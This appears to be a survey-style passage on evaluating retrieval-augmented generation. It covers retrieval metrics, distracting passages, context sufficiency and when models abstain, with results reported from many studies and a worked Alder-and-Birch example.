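Context recall is the share of the gold answer's claims that the context supports, so it needs no passage labels. In the example, P1 supports g1 (Alder cut $30m) and P4 supports g4 (Birch sold a plant). Nothing in the context supports g2 (Birch cut $50m) or g3 (Birch cut more), so context recall is 2/4. It is lower than recall@4 because two claims depend on the one missing passage, P5.

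Claim g3 needs P1 and P5 together, and labels on single passages cannot record that. If a retriever finds two of the three gold passages, recall@4 is 2/3 whichever two they are. Context recall is 3/4 if they are P1 and P5, and 2/4 for either of the other pairs. The grader has to read the whole context at once, because a grader that checked passages one at a time would never find support for g3, even if all three gold passages were retrieved.

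Ragas, a widely used evaluation toolkit, has four core metrics: context recall, context precision, faithfulness and answer relevance. *ragR* (2026) lists them in describing a version for the programming language R. For context precision, a grading model decides whether each returned passage was useful for reaching the gold answer. Ragas then averages the precision at the ranks of the useful passages. In the example, the useful passages are at ranks 1 and 4, so the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

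Context precision is calculated almost the same way as average precision, but it divides by the two useful passages that the retriever returned instead of the three that exist. A retriever that returned only P1 would therefore score 1. Context precision measures how well the retriever ordered what it found, so a tester has to read it alongside context recall.

Other toolkits use nearly the same name for a different quantity. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) describes the DeepEval toolkit's "contextual precision" as the fraction of returned passages that are relevant, which would give the example a score of 0.50.

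### Incomplete labels

All measures that rely on passage labels assume that the labels are complete, but in a large collection they rarely are. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) searched 21 million Wikipedia passages for answers to Natural Questions. They treated one passage per question as gold but acknowledge that others may also contain the answer.

Suppose the Alder and Birch collection had a sixth passage, a newspaper article that repeats Birch's $50m, and the retriever returned it instead of P3. The context would support all four gold claims, so context recall would be 4/4. Recall@4 would still be 2/3 and precision@4 still 2/4, because nobody had labelled the article as relevant.

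Labels can also be too generous. KILT, a collection of test sets based on Wikipedia, marks whole articles as evidence. Salemi and Zamani (2024) used it with 100-word passages in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, so they had to count every passage of a marked article as relevant. Another method accepts any passage that contains the gold answer word for word. It misses paraphrases, accepts passages where the same words occur by chance, and cannot handle long answers, which no passage contains verbatim.

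A grading model can label the returned passages instead. Trappolini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the question, the accepted answers and one passage at a time. These labels are enough to compute precision, but recall also requires counting the relevant passages the retriever missed, which would mean grading the entire collection. The researchers argue that recall has lost its meaning on the open web, where thousands of pages may be relevant to one question. Context recall avoids the problem because it divides by the number of claims in the gold answer.

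### Scoring a passage by the answer it produces

Salemi and Zamani tested how well retrieval scores predict answer quality. They used five KILT test sets and two retrievers, BM25 and the dense retriever Contriever. The generator was a version of Google's T5 with only 60 million parameters, which they trained to answer from 50 passages at a time. They scored both the retrieval and the answer for each question, then compared the two sets of scores using Kendall's τ. This is 1 if both scores put every pair of questions in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are opposite.

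Retrieval scores based on KILT's own labels predicted answer quality poorly. With BM25, τ was between 0.16 and 0.22 on Natural Questions, depending on the measure, and between 0.01 and 0.14 on HotpotQA. When Mistral 7B, a small language model, judged the relevance of each passage, τ on Natural Questions was never above 0.06. Counting any passage that contained the answer string as relevant raised τ to between 0.33 and 0.36.

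Their alternative, eRAG, takes the labels from the generator. The tester gives the generator the question and a single passage, scores the resulting answer against the gold answer, and uses that score as the passage's label. The tester then uses the labels for all the returned passages to compute precision, nDCG or any other ranking measure. With eRAG labels, τ rose to 0.49–0.53 on Natural Questions and 0.59–0.63 on HotpotQA. eRAG was also about 2.5 times faster than generating an answer from all 50 passages, because a model's computation grows with the square of the input length, so processing the passages separately takes less computation than processing them together.

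The Alder and Birch example shows the weakness of eRAG. A generator can state Alder's cut from P1 alone and how Birch paid from P4 alone, so each of these passages scores 1/4 if the tester uses claim recall. P2 leads to the false $70m and scores zero, and P3 also scores zero. If the tester uses exact match, as Salemi and Zamani did for HotpotQA, every passage scores zero because none yields the whole answer. No scoring rule gives credit for the comparison in g3.

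Surprisingly, then, the correlations were highest on HotpotQA, whose questions are supposed to need two passages. One reason may be that many of them can be answered from a single paragraph, as Min and colleagues found. The generator may also have been able to answer some questions without any passage. It would then answer those correctly whichever passage it was given, so every passage would get full marks and the final answer would be right too. The correlation would partly measure how easy the questions are, because it compares questions with each other. The generator is also very small by today's standards.

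### Whether irrelevant passages hurt

The lowest label eRAG can give a passage is zero, which means the passage contributes nothing. But a passage can also make an answer worse, and Cuconasu and colleagues studied when that happens. They distinguished two kinds of passage that don't contain the answer. Distracting passages are close to the subject of the question, so the retriever scores them highly. If someone asks for the colour of Napoleon's horse, a passage about the colour of his wife's horse is distracting. Random passages come from anywhere in the collection and have nothing to do with the question.

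The generator always received the gold passage, and the researchers added other passages around it. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, answered 56.4% of the questions correctly with the gold passage alone, 42.8% with one distracting passage before it, and 37.8% with 18 before it. When the 18 distracting passages came between the gold passage and the question, accuracy fell to 23.5%.

By contrast, when 14 random passages came before the gold passage, Llama 2's accuracy was 58.6%, slightly higher than with the gold passage alone. MPT, another small model of that time, rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages. In a more realistic test, the generator received four retrieved passages, which might not include a gold one, and adding 15 random passages raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. This 35% relative improvement made the paper well known. Even strings of random words helped.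 Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that the extra text keeps the model's attention from collapsing onto too few words, but they had no firm explanation.

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) argue that the gain had a more ordinary cause. They first repeated the original experiments and got nearly the same numbers, then examined the instructions. The prompt demanded an answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and told the model to write "NO-RES" if the passages did not contain the answer. The setup also cut off the output after 15 tokens and sent the prompt to chat models as plain text, without the markers they expect around a user's message.

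In one severe case, adding random passages helped Llama 3 8B only by stopping it from returning blanks to fill in instead of answers. The model answered 14.6% of the questions from the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. In the run with only the gold passage, 73.6% of its outputs were blanks, such as a line followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)".

Mazuryk and colleagues then added the chat markers, allowed 100 tokens, and removed the five-token rule and the "NO-RES" option. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the gold passage is closest to the question.

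| Generator | Original prompt, gold passage only | Original prompt, 14 random passages added | Corrected prompt, gold passage only | Corrected prompt, 14 random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

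With the corrected prompt, random passages lowered scores by a fraction of a point to about two and a half points. With another wording, which let the model reply that it was unsure, they raised Qwen 2.5's score by about two points but did not raise any other model's. Random passages seem to make little difference as long as the answer is also in the context.

Distracting passages are still harmful. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the original drop, though their corrected prompts covered only random passages. Trappolini and colleagues, who used a more conventional prompt, gave six open models one relevant passage and four others that were either strongly or weakly distracting. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the strong distractors, although recall, precision and nDCG were the same in both conditions. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, scored 78.7% with the strong distractors and 87.8% with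 the weak ones.

Answers depend heavily on whether the retriever supplies a relevant passage. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, gave models a single passage per question. On trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly with no passage, the model abstained 97.6% of the time when given a random passage. When given a distracting passage, it abstained 61.8% of the time and answered wrongly 29.7% of the time. The base version of the model, before its training to follow instructions, still answered 89.4% correctly with a random passage. Instruction training had taught the model to decline when the context is useless, even when it knew the answer.

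These models are from 2025 or earlier, but misleading passages still lead current models to wrong answers. On the questions that Tao and colleagues rebuilt, most of the wrong answers matched the answer at the end of a false chain.

### Subtracting marks for misleading passages

Trappolini and colleagues used these findings to design a retrieval measure called UDCG (utility and distraction-aware cumulative gain), which gives each passage a utility between −1 and 1. The tester shows the generator the question and one passage, tells it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer, and records the probability that it does not abstain. The utility is this probability if the passage is relevant and minus this probability if it is irrelevant, since a model that answers from an irrelevant passage is being misled.

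UDCG multiplies each negative utility by one third, averages the utilities of all k passages, and applies the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to keep the score between 0 and 1.

In the Alder and Birch example, suppose the gold passages count as relevant and the utilities are 0.9 for P1, −0.9 for P2, −0.1 for P3 and 0.8 for P4. The positive average is 1.7/4 = 0.425 and the negative average is −1.0/4 = −0.25, so UDCG is σ(0.425 − 0.25/3) = 0.585. If a harmless passage with a utility of −0.1 replaced the mistaken news item P2, UDCG would rise to 0.601, while recall@4 and precision@4 would not change. The difference looks small because the formula limits scores to between about 0.42 and 0.73.

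To test whether UDCG predicts answers, Trappolini and colleagues drew ten contexts of five passages for each question from the retriever's top 25. They ranked the contexts by outcome, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers. They then compared this ranking with each measure's ranking using Spearman's correlation, another rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation was 0.56 for nDCG, 0.59 for precision, 0.67 for UDCG and 0.31 for eRAG. A version of UDCG that learned a weight for each position in the prompt did hardly any better, so the effect of position seems minor in realistic contexts. Precision, which ignores order, beat nDCG for the same generators on nearly every test set.

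The result for eRAG contradicts Salemi and Zamani's, and the study designs explain much of the disagreement. Trappolini and colleagues compared contexts for the same question, so differences in question difficulty could not raise the correlation. They also counted an answer as correct only if the context held a relevant passage, so a correct answer from the model's memory counted against the context. This favours measures built on relevance labels over eRAG, which gives a passage full marks for such an answer. Finally, they scored eRAG's answers by word overlap. A tester who wants to know whether users get correct answers from any source would probably see a smaller gap between the measures.

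A separate experiment simulated a perfect reranker that picks the best five of 25 passages according to their labels. With ordinary relevance labels, Llama 3.3 70B answered 78.4% of the questions correctly and 9.5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. With utility labels, which penalise distractors, it answered 80.2% correctly and 3.0% wrongly. A perfect score on the ordinary measures therefore still leaves avoidable errors, and penalising distractors helps mostly by reducing wrong answers.

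UDCG needs the generator's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and the experiments covered only questions that one passage can answer. Its labels would also be hard to apply to a question like the Alder and Birch one, because no single passage is enough to answer it.

### Whether separate improvements add up

Developers usually test one change at a time, such as a new reranker, and keep it if the score rises. This works only if the changes still help when combined. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested that assumption in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* with LASAGNA, an open-source framework for replacing one stage of a system without changing the rest.

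They varied eight parts of the system: the model that turns text into vectors, document splitting, the enrichment of passages before indexing, the retrieval method, query rewriting, reranking, context compression, and "agentic gates" that check evidence or drafts. Each part had two to five options, which gives 30,720 combinations. They chose 242 of these with a statistical method designed to reveal as many effects as possible in a limited number of runs. They dropped 63 that used graph-based enrichment, after a separate test showed that it brought no measurable gain in nDCG. Another 12 timed out, which left 167. They added 138 configurations in 24 smaller experiments and a series of runs on larger collections.

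The collection combined about 5,000 documents from eight test sets, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Levy and colleagues scored retrieval by nDCG@10 on 93 questions and faithfulness by the Ragas method on 56 others. GPT-5.1 wrote and graded the answers, and replacing the grader changed the faithfulness scores but not the ranking of the main systems.

The baseline system had an nDCG@10 of 0.412. Three changes gave the largest gains when tested separately:

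- adding a reranker
- switching off a filter that drops passages too similar to those already chosen
- adding prefixes with information about a passage's source document

Together the three should have raised nDCG by 46.6%, to about 0.60, but the system that contained all of them raised it by 17.2%, to about 0.48. Levy and colleagues checked 17 combinations and found shortfalls of 7% to 72% of the predicted gain, with a median of 41%.

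Their explanation is that the changes partly do the same job. A reranker already pushes weak passages down the list, so switching off the filter helps less. Likewise, a reranker helped less when the vectors were good enough to find strong candidates by themselves. The system with all three changes also differed from the baseline in other ways, such as how it split the documents, which may account for some of the shortfall.

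Gains in faithfulness seemed to add up better. Four changes were predicted to raise it by 28% together, and the best complete system raised it by 32%. This is weaker evidence than the retrieval result, because Levy and colleagues picked the best of many systems after seeing the results, which favours a high number. When they tried all 20 combinations of query rewriting and gates, half were at least two points away from the sum of the separate effects. With one type of gate, splitting a question into sub-questions did 4.7 points better than predicted, and adding related queries did 4.1 points worse.

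A formal test set before the experiments required interactions between pairs of choices to explain at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness, but they explained less. The test was also hard to carry out, because estimating all the pairs takes 232 parameters and only 167 configurations remained. The shortfall in retrieval gains is the firm finding, and it does not depend on this test.

### Retrieval scores and faithfulness pull apart

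Across the matched configurations, the correlation between nDCG and faithfulness was −0.01. The vector model and passage enrichment affected retrieval most but had little influence on faithfulness, which query rewriting and gates affected most. Four complete systems, tested on a separate mixture of questions, show the trade-off.

| System | nDCG@10 | Faithfulness | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
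| Speed | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.7 s |
| Standard | 0.860 | 0.739 | 5.3 s |
| Balanced | 0.840 | 0.911 | 12.3 s |
| Max-Reliable | 0.804 | 0.916 | 14.2 s |

Balanced and Max-Reliable check their evidence in up to three rounds, which raises faithfulness but takes time. Checking can also remove supporting evidence, as it did in one multi-passage question when a gate removed 14 of the 15 passages.

In a smaller test with 250 biomedical questions and GPT-4o-mini as the generator, Bal and Puhan also found that retrieval scores varied much more than faithfulness. Contextual precision ranged from 0.671 to 0.852 across five retrieval methods, while faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902. Their prompt told the model to say when the evidence was insufficient, so its answers could still be faithful when the passages were poor if it said little.

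Good retrieval may still be useful. An answer can be faithful to the wrong passages, so faithfulness is a poor measure of the benefits of finding the right ones. Those benefits should appear in correctness, but the main results of the LASAGNA study do not relate nDCG to correctness.

### Rankings that change with the size of the collection

Levy and colleagues also enlarged the collection in steps to 200,000 documents, adding material from the same subject areas that was not relevant to any test question. Standard had the best nDCG at 5,000 and 15,000 documents. Balanced led from 25,000 upwards, and at 200,000 its score was 13.7% higher. Speed's and Standard's scores fell steadily as the collection grew, while those of Balanced and Max-Reliable stayed about level. They attribute Balanced's steadiness to keeping more candidate passages and merging related ones.

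The lead is statistically reliable only at 200,000 documents. The gap was in the same direction at 25,000 and 100,000, but three runs were too few to be sure. Faithfulness followed a different pattern. It peaked at about 50,000 documents for the three slower systems, dipped at 100,000 and then recovered, possibly because a larger collection holds more passages that repeat the same facts. On three other test sets with 100,000 to 200,000 documents, lighter systems came close to the heavier ones in quality and answered 10 to 20 times faster. A developer who picks a system using a small sample of the documents may therefore have to choose again on the full collection.

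### Whether the generator uses what the retriever ranked highest

A retrieval score can also fail to predict answer quality because the generator relies on different passages from those the retriever ranked highest. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAG-E, a tool for measuring this mismatch.

RAG-E first records the generator's answer with all the passages. It then removes different combinations of passages and measures how probable the same answer remains. A passage's influence is its Shapley value, a weighted average of how much it adds to the answer's probability across all combinations of the other passages. Ten passages have 1,024 combinations, so the tool runs at most 100 and estimates the rest by repeated sampling.

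RAG-E then compares the passages' influence with their retriever scores. It converts the positive influences into shares that add up to 1 and counts a passage as used if its share exceeds 1.5/n, where n is the number of passages. Its measure, WARG (weighted alignment between retriever and generator), is the average retriever score of the used passages minus that of the unused ones, divided by the largest value this difference could have for the same number of used passages. WARG is 1 if the generator used exactly the top-ranked passages and negative if it preferred the low-ranked ones.

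Suppose the retriever gave P1 to P4 the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If the answer uses two of these passages, the mean score of the used passages can exceed that of the unused ones by at most 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30.

| Passages used | Average score, used | Average score, unused | WARG |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 and P4 | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.33 |
| P1 and P4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| P1 and P2 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1 |

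The invented answer drew on P2 and P4. A better generator would have used the two gold passages, P1 and P4, and would score 0 on WARG. A generator that used Alder's true figure and the false one would get the top score. WARG measures agreement with the retriever, so a generator that makes up for a bad ranking scores lower.

Randl and colleagues tested two dense retrievers and three generators with 7 to 12 billion parameters, giving each generator ten passages per question. They use "wasted retrieval" for cases where the retriever's top-ranked passage is not among the three that most influenced the generator, and "noise distraction" for cases where the generator's most influential passage is not among the retriever's top three. Wasted retrieval occurred in 16.0% to 77.5% of the questions, and noise distraction in 15.0% to 83.0%.

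If influence had nothing to do with rank, the passage that most influenced the generator would fall outside the retriever's top three of ten in 70% of cases. On PopQA, a set of questions about single facts, the figure was 76% to 83% for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This is above chance, so the retriever's order carried no useful information about which passages they relied on. With the same retrievers, the figure for Gemma 3 12B was 31.5% to 38.5%. On QAMPARI, whose questions have several answers spread over different passages, Qwen's figure was as low as 15%.

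"Noise distraction" can be a misleading name, because the low-ranked passage may equally be the one with the answer, which the retriever placed too low. The rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Correct answers tended to go with high agreement. They had a high WARG more than twice as often as a low one on PopQA, and more than four times as often on QAMPARI. The samples were small, at 200 and 100 questions. The passages averaged between 50 and 90 words and the generators are all from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for a current model that reads longer passages.

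## Did the retrieved passages hold enough to answer?

To judge whether the generator had enough information to answer or should have declined, which a ranking score doesn't show, Joren and colleagues label each pair of question and context as sufficient or insufficient. Under their formal definition, the context is sufficient as long as the question has some plausible answer given that context. "Plausible" means that the answer is the right kind of thing, so the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a place.

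### Sufficiency without a gold answer

An entailment check tests whether the context supports the gold answer, while a sufficiency check tests whether it supports any definite answer. A context that entails the gold answer is always sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail the gold answer. For example, the gold answer may be about one person and the passages about another with the same name.

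A context can be sufficient for a wrong answer. In the Alder and Birch question, suppose the retriever had returned P5 instead of P1. The context would then include the claims that Alder cut its debt by $70m and that Birch cut its debt by $50m and sold a plant to pay for it. These claims support a complete answer, so the context is sufficient, although the answer names the wrong company. The context recall would be 2/4, the same as for the context the retriever actually returned.

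Joren and colleagues add rules for three harder cases:

- For multi-hop questions, a reader may combine facts from the context but may not supply a missing link, as in the earlier example of Bob's birthplace.
- An ambiguous question is answerable if the context separates its meanings and answers them. "What sport does Mia play?" has sufficient context if the passages mention a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball.
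- If the context itself is ambiguous, it must contain something that settles the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish Ali's country, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

The passages actually retrieved for Alder and Birch are insufficient for two reasons. Birch's total is missing because the retriever didn't return P5, and P1 and P2 give different figures for Alder. Joren and colleagues count contradictory information as insufficient. Adding P5 would supply Birch's total, but the answer would still depend on which Alder figure is right. Birch cut more if Alder's figure is $30m, and Alder cut more if it is $70m. A reader could reasonably trust the annual report over the news item, but the rules don't cover whether a grader may do so.

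### Labelling contexts automatically

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand, then compared five automatic methods with those labels. They made the pairs difficult by including passages that mention the right names but lack the answer. The best method was Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt. The prompt tells the model to list the smaller questions it must settle, answer them, and then give a label.

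| Method | Needs a gold answer? | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| FLAMe, a smaller grading model | No | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% |
| Gold answer appears in the context | Yes | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% |

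The entailment model was rarely wrong when it found support, but it missed many sufficient contexts, as the definition predicts. Searching the passages for the gold answer did well for such a crude check. The best method beat this string search by 14 of the 115 items.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, showed that a test of sufficiency can easily measure something else. They paired sufficient contexts with insufficient ones and counted how often a scorer ranked the sufficient one higher, with 50% as chance. In one test set, a scorer that only counted passages got 89.1% right, because the insufficient contexts tended to have fewer. In their HotpotQA pairs, which swap a gold passage for a distracting one, a measure of shared words got 94.1%. When they added the same 20 passages to both contexts in each pair, its score fell to 51.0%.

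Their own scorer, RINSE, combines three checks: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model that reads them together treats them as sufficient. It ranked an average of 83.7% of pairs correctly across six test sets. A frontier model asked directly whether the passages were sufficient got 78.4%. This suggests that Gemini's 93% is optimistic for near-misses, although the two figures are not comparable because they come from different items and measures.

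### What models did in 2024

Joren and colleagues used Gemini's labels to sort the results of several generators. Gemini labelled 55.4% of the MuSiQue contexts insufficient, although each question's paragraphs are supposed to include all the gold ones. Some of these contexts may lack a link between two hops. Gemini may also have been too strict, which can't be checked against the hand-labelled items because none of them came from MuSiQue.

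The larger models still answered 35 to 62% of the questions correctly when the retrieved passages were labeled "insufficient". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Generator | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | Hand-labelled, sufficient | Hand-labelled, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.4 | 49.5 | 84.1 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 83.4 | 61.4 | 82.5 | 23.1 |
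| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 40.4 | 85.7 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 23.3 | 10.1 | 71.4 | 9.6 |

Right answers were much rarer on the contexts that people had judged insufficient. Those contexts came with different questions, so labelling errors may not explain the whole gap, but they probably explain some of it.

Joren and colleagues read through the right answers and found several other explanations. The generator often knew the answer from training. It also has an even chance of guessing correctly when a question is yes/no or offers two options, such as two bands. For multi-hop questions, the context may supply one step while the generator knows the other from training. One question asked which role an actress had played in *Married... with Children*, and the context identified the actress but not the role. Passages can also help the generator guess which meaning of an ambiguous question the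 test intends.

Models also abstained less once they had passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, GPT-4o on 34.4% and 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100% and 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context makes a model more confident, but the drop is weak evidence for that. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, and 77.4% of the FreshQA contexts were sufficient, so an ideal system would have abstained on at most 23% of those questions. The wrong answers on the hand-labelled insufficient contexts are better evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly 40.4% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.5%.

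### Deciding when to answer

Abstaining whenever the grading model labels the context insufficient would lose all the right answers just described, so Joren and colleagues combined that label with the generator's confidence in its own answer. For open models, they sampled 20 answers per question and had the model repeatedly judge whether they were correct. That many calls would be expensive with commercial models, so they asked those for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

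A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past results, combines the two signals to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. The system abstains when that chance is above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and the selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. The best threshold depends on how serious a mistake is. Under the four-point penalty described earlier, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 80%.

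Adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10% compared with confidence alone. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only its safest questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% right overall, the regression gave the label no weight and selective accuracy did not improve.

Joren and colleagues tried to train Mistral 7B to abstain by fine-tuning it on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the answers to 400 that had insufficient context with "I don't know". Its abstentions instead fell from 11.8% to 2.2% of test questions, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Later training methods do increase abstention, but Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, found that better refusal behaviour does not necessarily bring higher overall accuracy.

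### Missing evidence and newer models

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), the closest repeat on newer models, reached a different result about abstention. It tested 27 models with questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The corpus was the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 asked about things that the wiki documented only later, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. The passages could not supply these answers, and the models were unlikely to have learned them in training. The study measured how often each model responded that it lacked the answer.

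They ran some models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. The table gives the percentage of correct abstentions on the 300 unanswerable questions.

| Generator | No passages | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 40 configurations | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 6.0 | 83.3 | 76.0 |
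| Qwen3.5 27B, with reasoning | 0.5 | 15.6 | 12.8 |

Passages raised correct abstention here, whereas Joren and colleagues saw abstention fall. Much of the difference comes from the questions. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions over all questions, many of which the passages made answerable, but none of the 300 questions here became answerable. Thakur and colleagues also count it as a failure if a model denies that the item exists. Qwen3 32B, for example, replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so gave 0 armour points. Such denials made up 32.4% of replies without passages and 13.8% with one search.

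In *DeclineCraft*, the model could ask for up to two more rounds of searching if it judged the context insufficient. This lowered correct abstention by ten points on average and raised accuracy on the answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product built in the hope that more searching helps, which keeps looking for sufficient context before it answers. The *DeclineCraft* result doesn't necessarily conflict with that approach, because its prompt asked the model whether the context was sufficient, not whether to give up.

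Models are much worse at recognising that they can't answer when the passages are on the right subject than when they are irrelevant. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gave generators five irrelevant passages per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognised over 99% of the time that they couldn't answer, and GPT-5 nano did so 94% of the time. On the *Minecraft* questions, with one search, Gemini abstained correctly 77.7% of the time, Gemma 83.3% and GPT-5 nano 59.0%. The prompts and questions differ, but a test that uses only irrelevant passages clearly overstates how well a system abstains.

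Small open models often answer without enough evidence, even when told to abstain. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Some also refused too many questions that had sufficient evidence. Qwen3 14B answered 40.7% of the insufficient cases but refused 27.0% of the sufficient ones. The same trade-off appears among models trained to abstain. Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

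Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size or release date and correct abstention, although larger models did answer more accurately. Their 27 models include none from Anthropic and only the smaller versions of GPT-5, so the result may not extend to the strongest systems. There is less evidence on those systems, and it concerns whether they rely on the passages, not whether they abstain. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a team's account of a contest in scientific question answering, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from parametric knowledge when the retrieved passages were noisy. GPT-5.5 still led most of the official rankings.

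Abstaining can be a mistake when the model already knows the answer. After their models declined to answer questions they could answer without passages, Yeh and Li argue that an ideal system would point out the missing evidence and still give the answer it knows.

### Questions that the context partly covers

The Alder and Birch context gets the same yes-or-no label as one with nothing useful in it, although P4 fully answers the last part of the question. Judging each part of the question separately is more informative.

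| Part of the question | Evidence in the context | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| How much Alder cut | $30m in P1, $70m in P2 | No, the passages conflict |
| How much Birch cut | None | No |
| Which company cut more | Depends on both amounts | No |
| How Birch paid | P4: it sold a plant | Yes |

This resembles context recall but needs no gold answer, since the parts come from the question. Some systems already use finer labels. The prompt in *MARA* (2026) offers three grades: sufficient, partially sufficient and insufficient. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a grading model gives a yes-or-no verdict and lists the missing facts, which the system can use for its next search. For this context, the list would contain Birch's total. The conflict over Alder's figure doesn't clearly belong on the list, because nothing about Alder is missing.

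*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a November 2026 pilot that tested what models do with the part of a question their reference material doesn't cover. Mohammadi wrote five three-part questions, for example about the fees, living costs and right to work of a foreign master's student. For each question, he prepared six sets of reference material, which covered one part, two parts or all three. He ran each of the 30 resulting cases five times on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, putting the material directly in the prompt instead of using a retriever.

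A grading model judged every part of each reply. If the material didn't cover a part, the reply was supposed to say so or stay silent on it. A hedged claim still counted as a claim, and a true claim from outside the material still counted as unsupported. Many cases made an unsupported conclusion tempting. In one, according to the material, a visa applicant pays a health surcharge and the family has the same entitlement, but what the payment buys was left out. A reply could easily conclude, without support, that healthcare is then free for everyone.

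When the prompt only supplied the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama about 90%. Both also added something unsupported to about a quarter of the parts it did cover. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say so when it didn't cover a part. The rates for uncovered parts fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama, but Llama became a little too cautious and withheld 7% of the answers it could have given.

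Most of the remaining errors overstated the material. For example, the material said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, but a model answered that the required score is 6.5. The number of these errors counted depends a good deal on which model does the grading. The pilot is small, one person wrote all the cases, and neither model is among the strongest, but the effect of the instruction is too large to explain by chance.

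A passage can also cover the right part of a question in too little detail. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) give the example of a question about which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The gold answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the passage names only "hyperlipidemia", the broader family. They wrote 856 multiple-choice questions with "not enough information" as an option and compared passages that named the disease, only its family, or neither.

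Three small models abstained 13.8 points less often when the passages named only the disease's family than when they named neither the disease nor the family, after allowing for how the models answered without passages. When the models did answer from passages naming only the family, they were right 45 to 59% of the time, compared with 84 to 95% when the passages named the disease. To check the cause, Rayeed and colleagues took passages that named the disease and either replaced its name with the family's or deleted the sentence containing it. The models abstained 17.4 points less often after the replacement than after the deletion.

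Whether the family name helps depends on the scoring. Qwen2.5 7B got 26.5% right and 18.1% wrong with it, and 13.8% right and 2.5% wrong with neither name. Accuracy is therefore higher with the family name, but if each wrong answer loses a point, the score drops from 11.3 to 8.4. The effect persisted with an explicit instruction to abstain, and also with a 14-billion-parameter model. All the models date from around 2024, and current ones might give fewer wrong answers.

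### Conflicting and false passages

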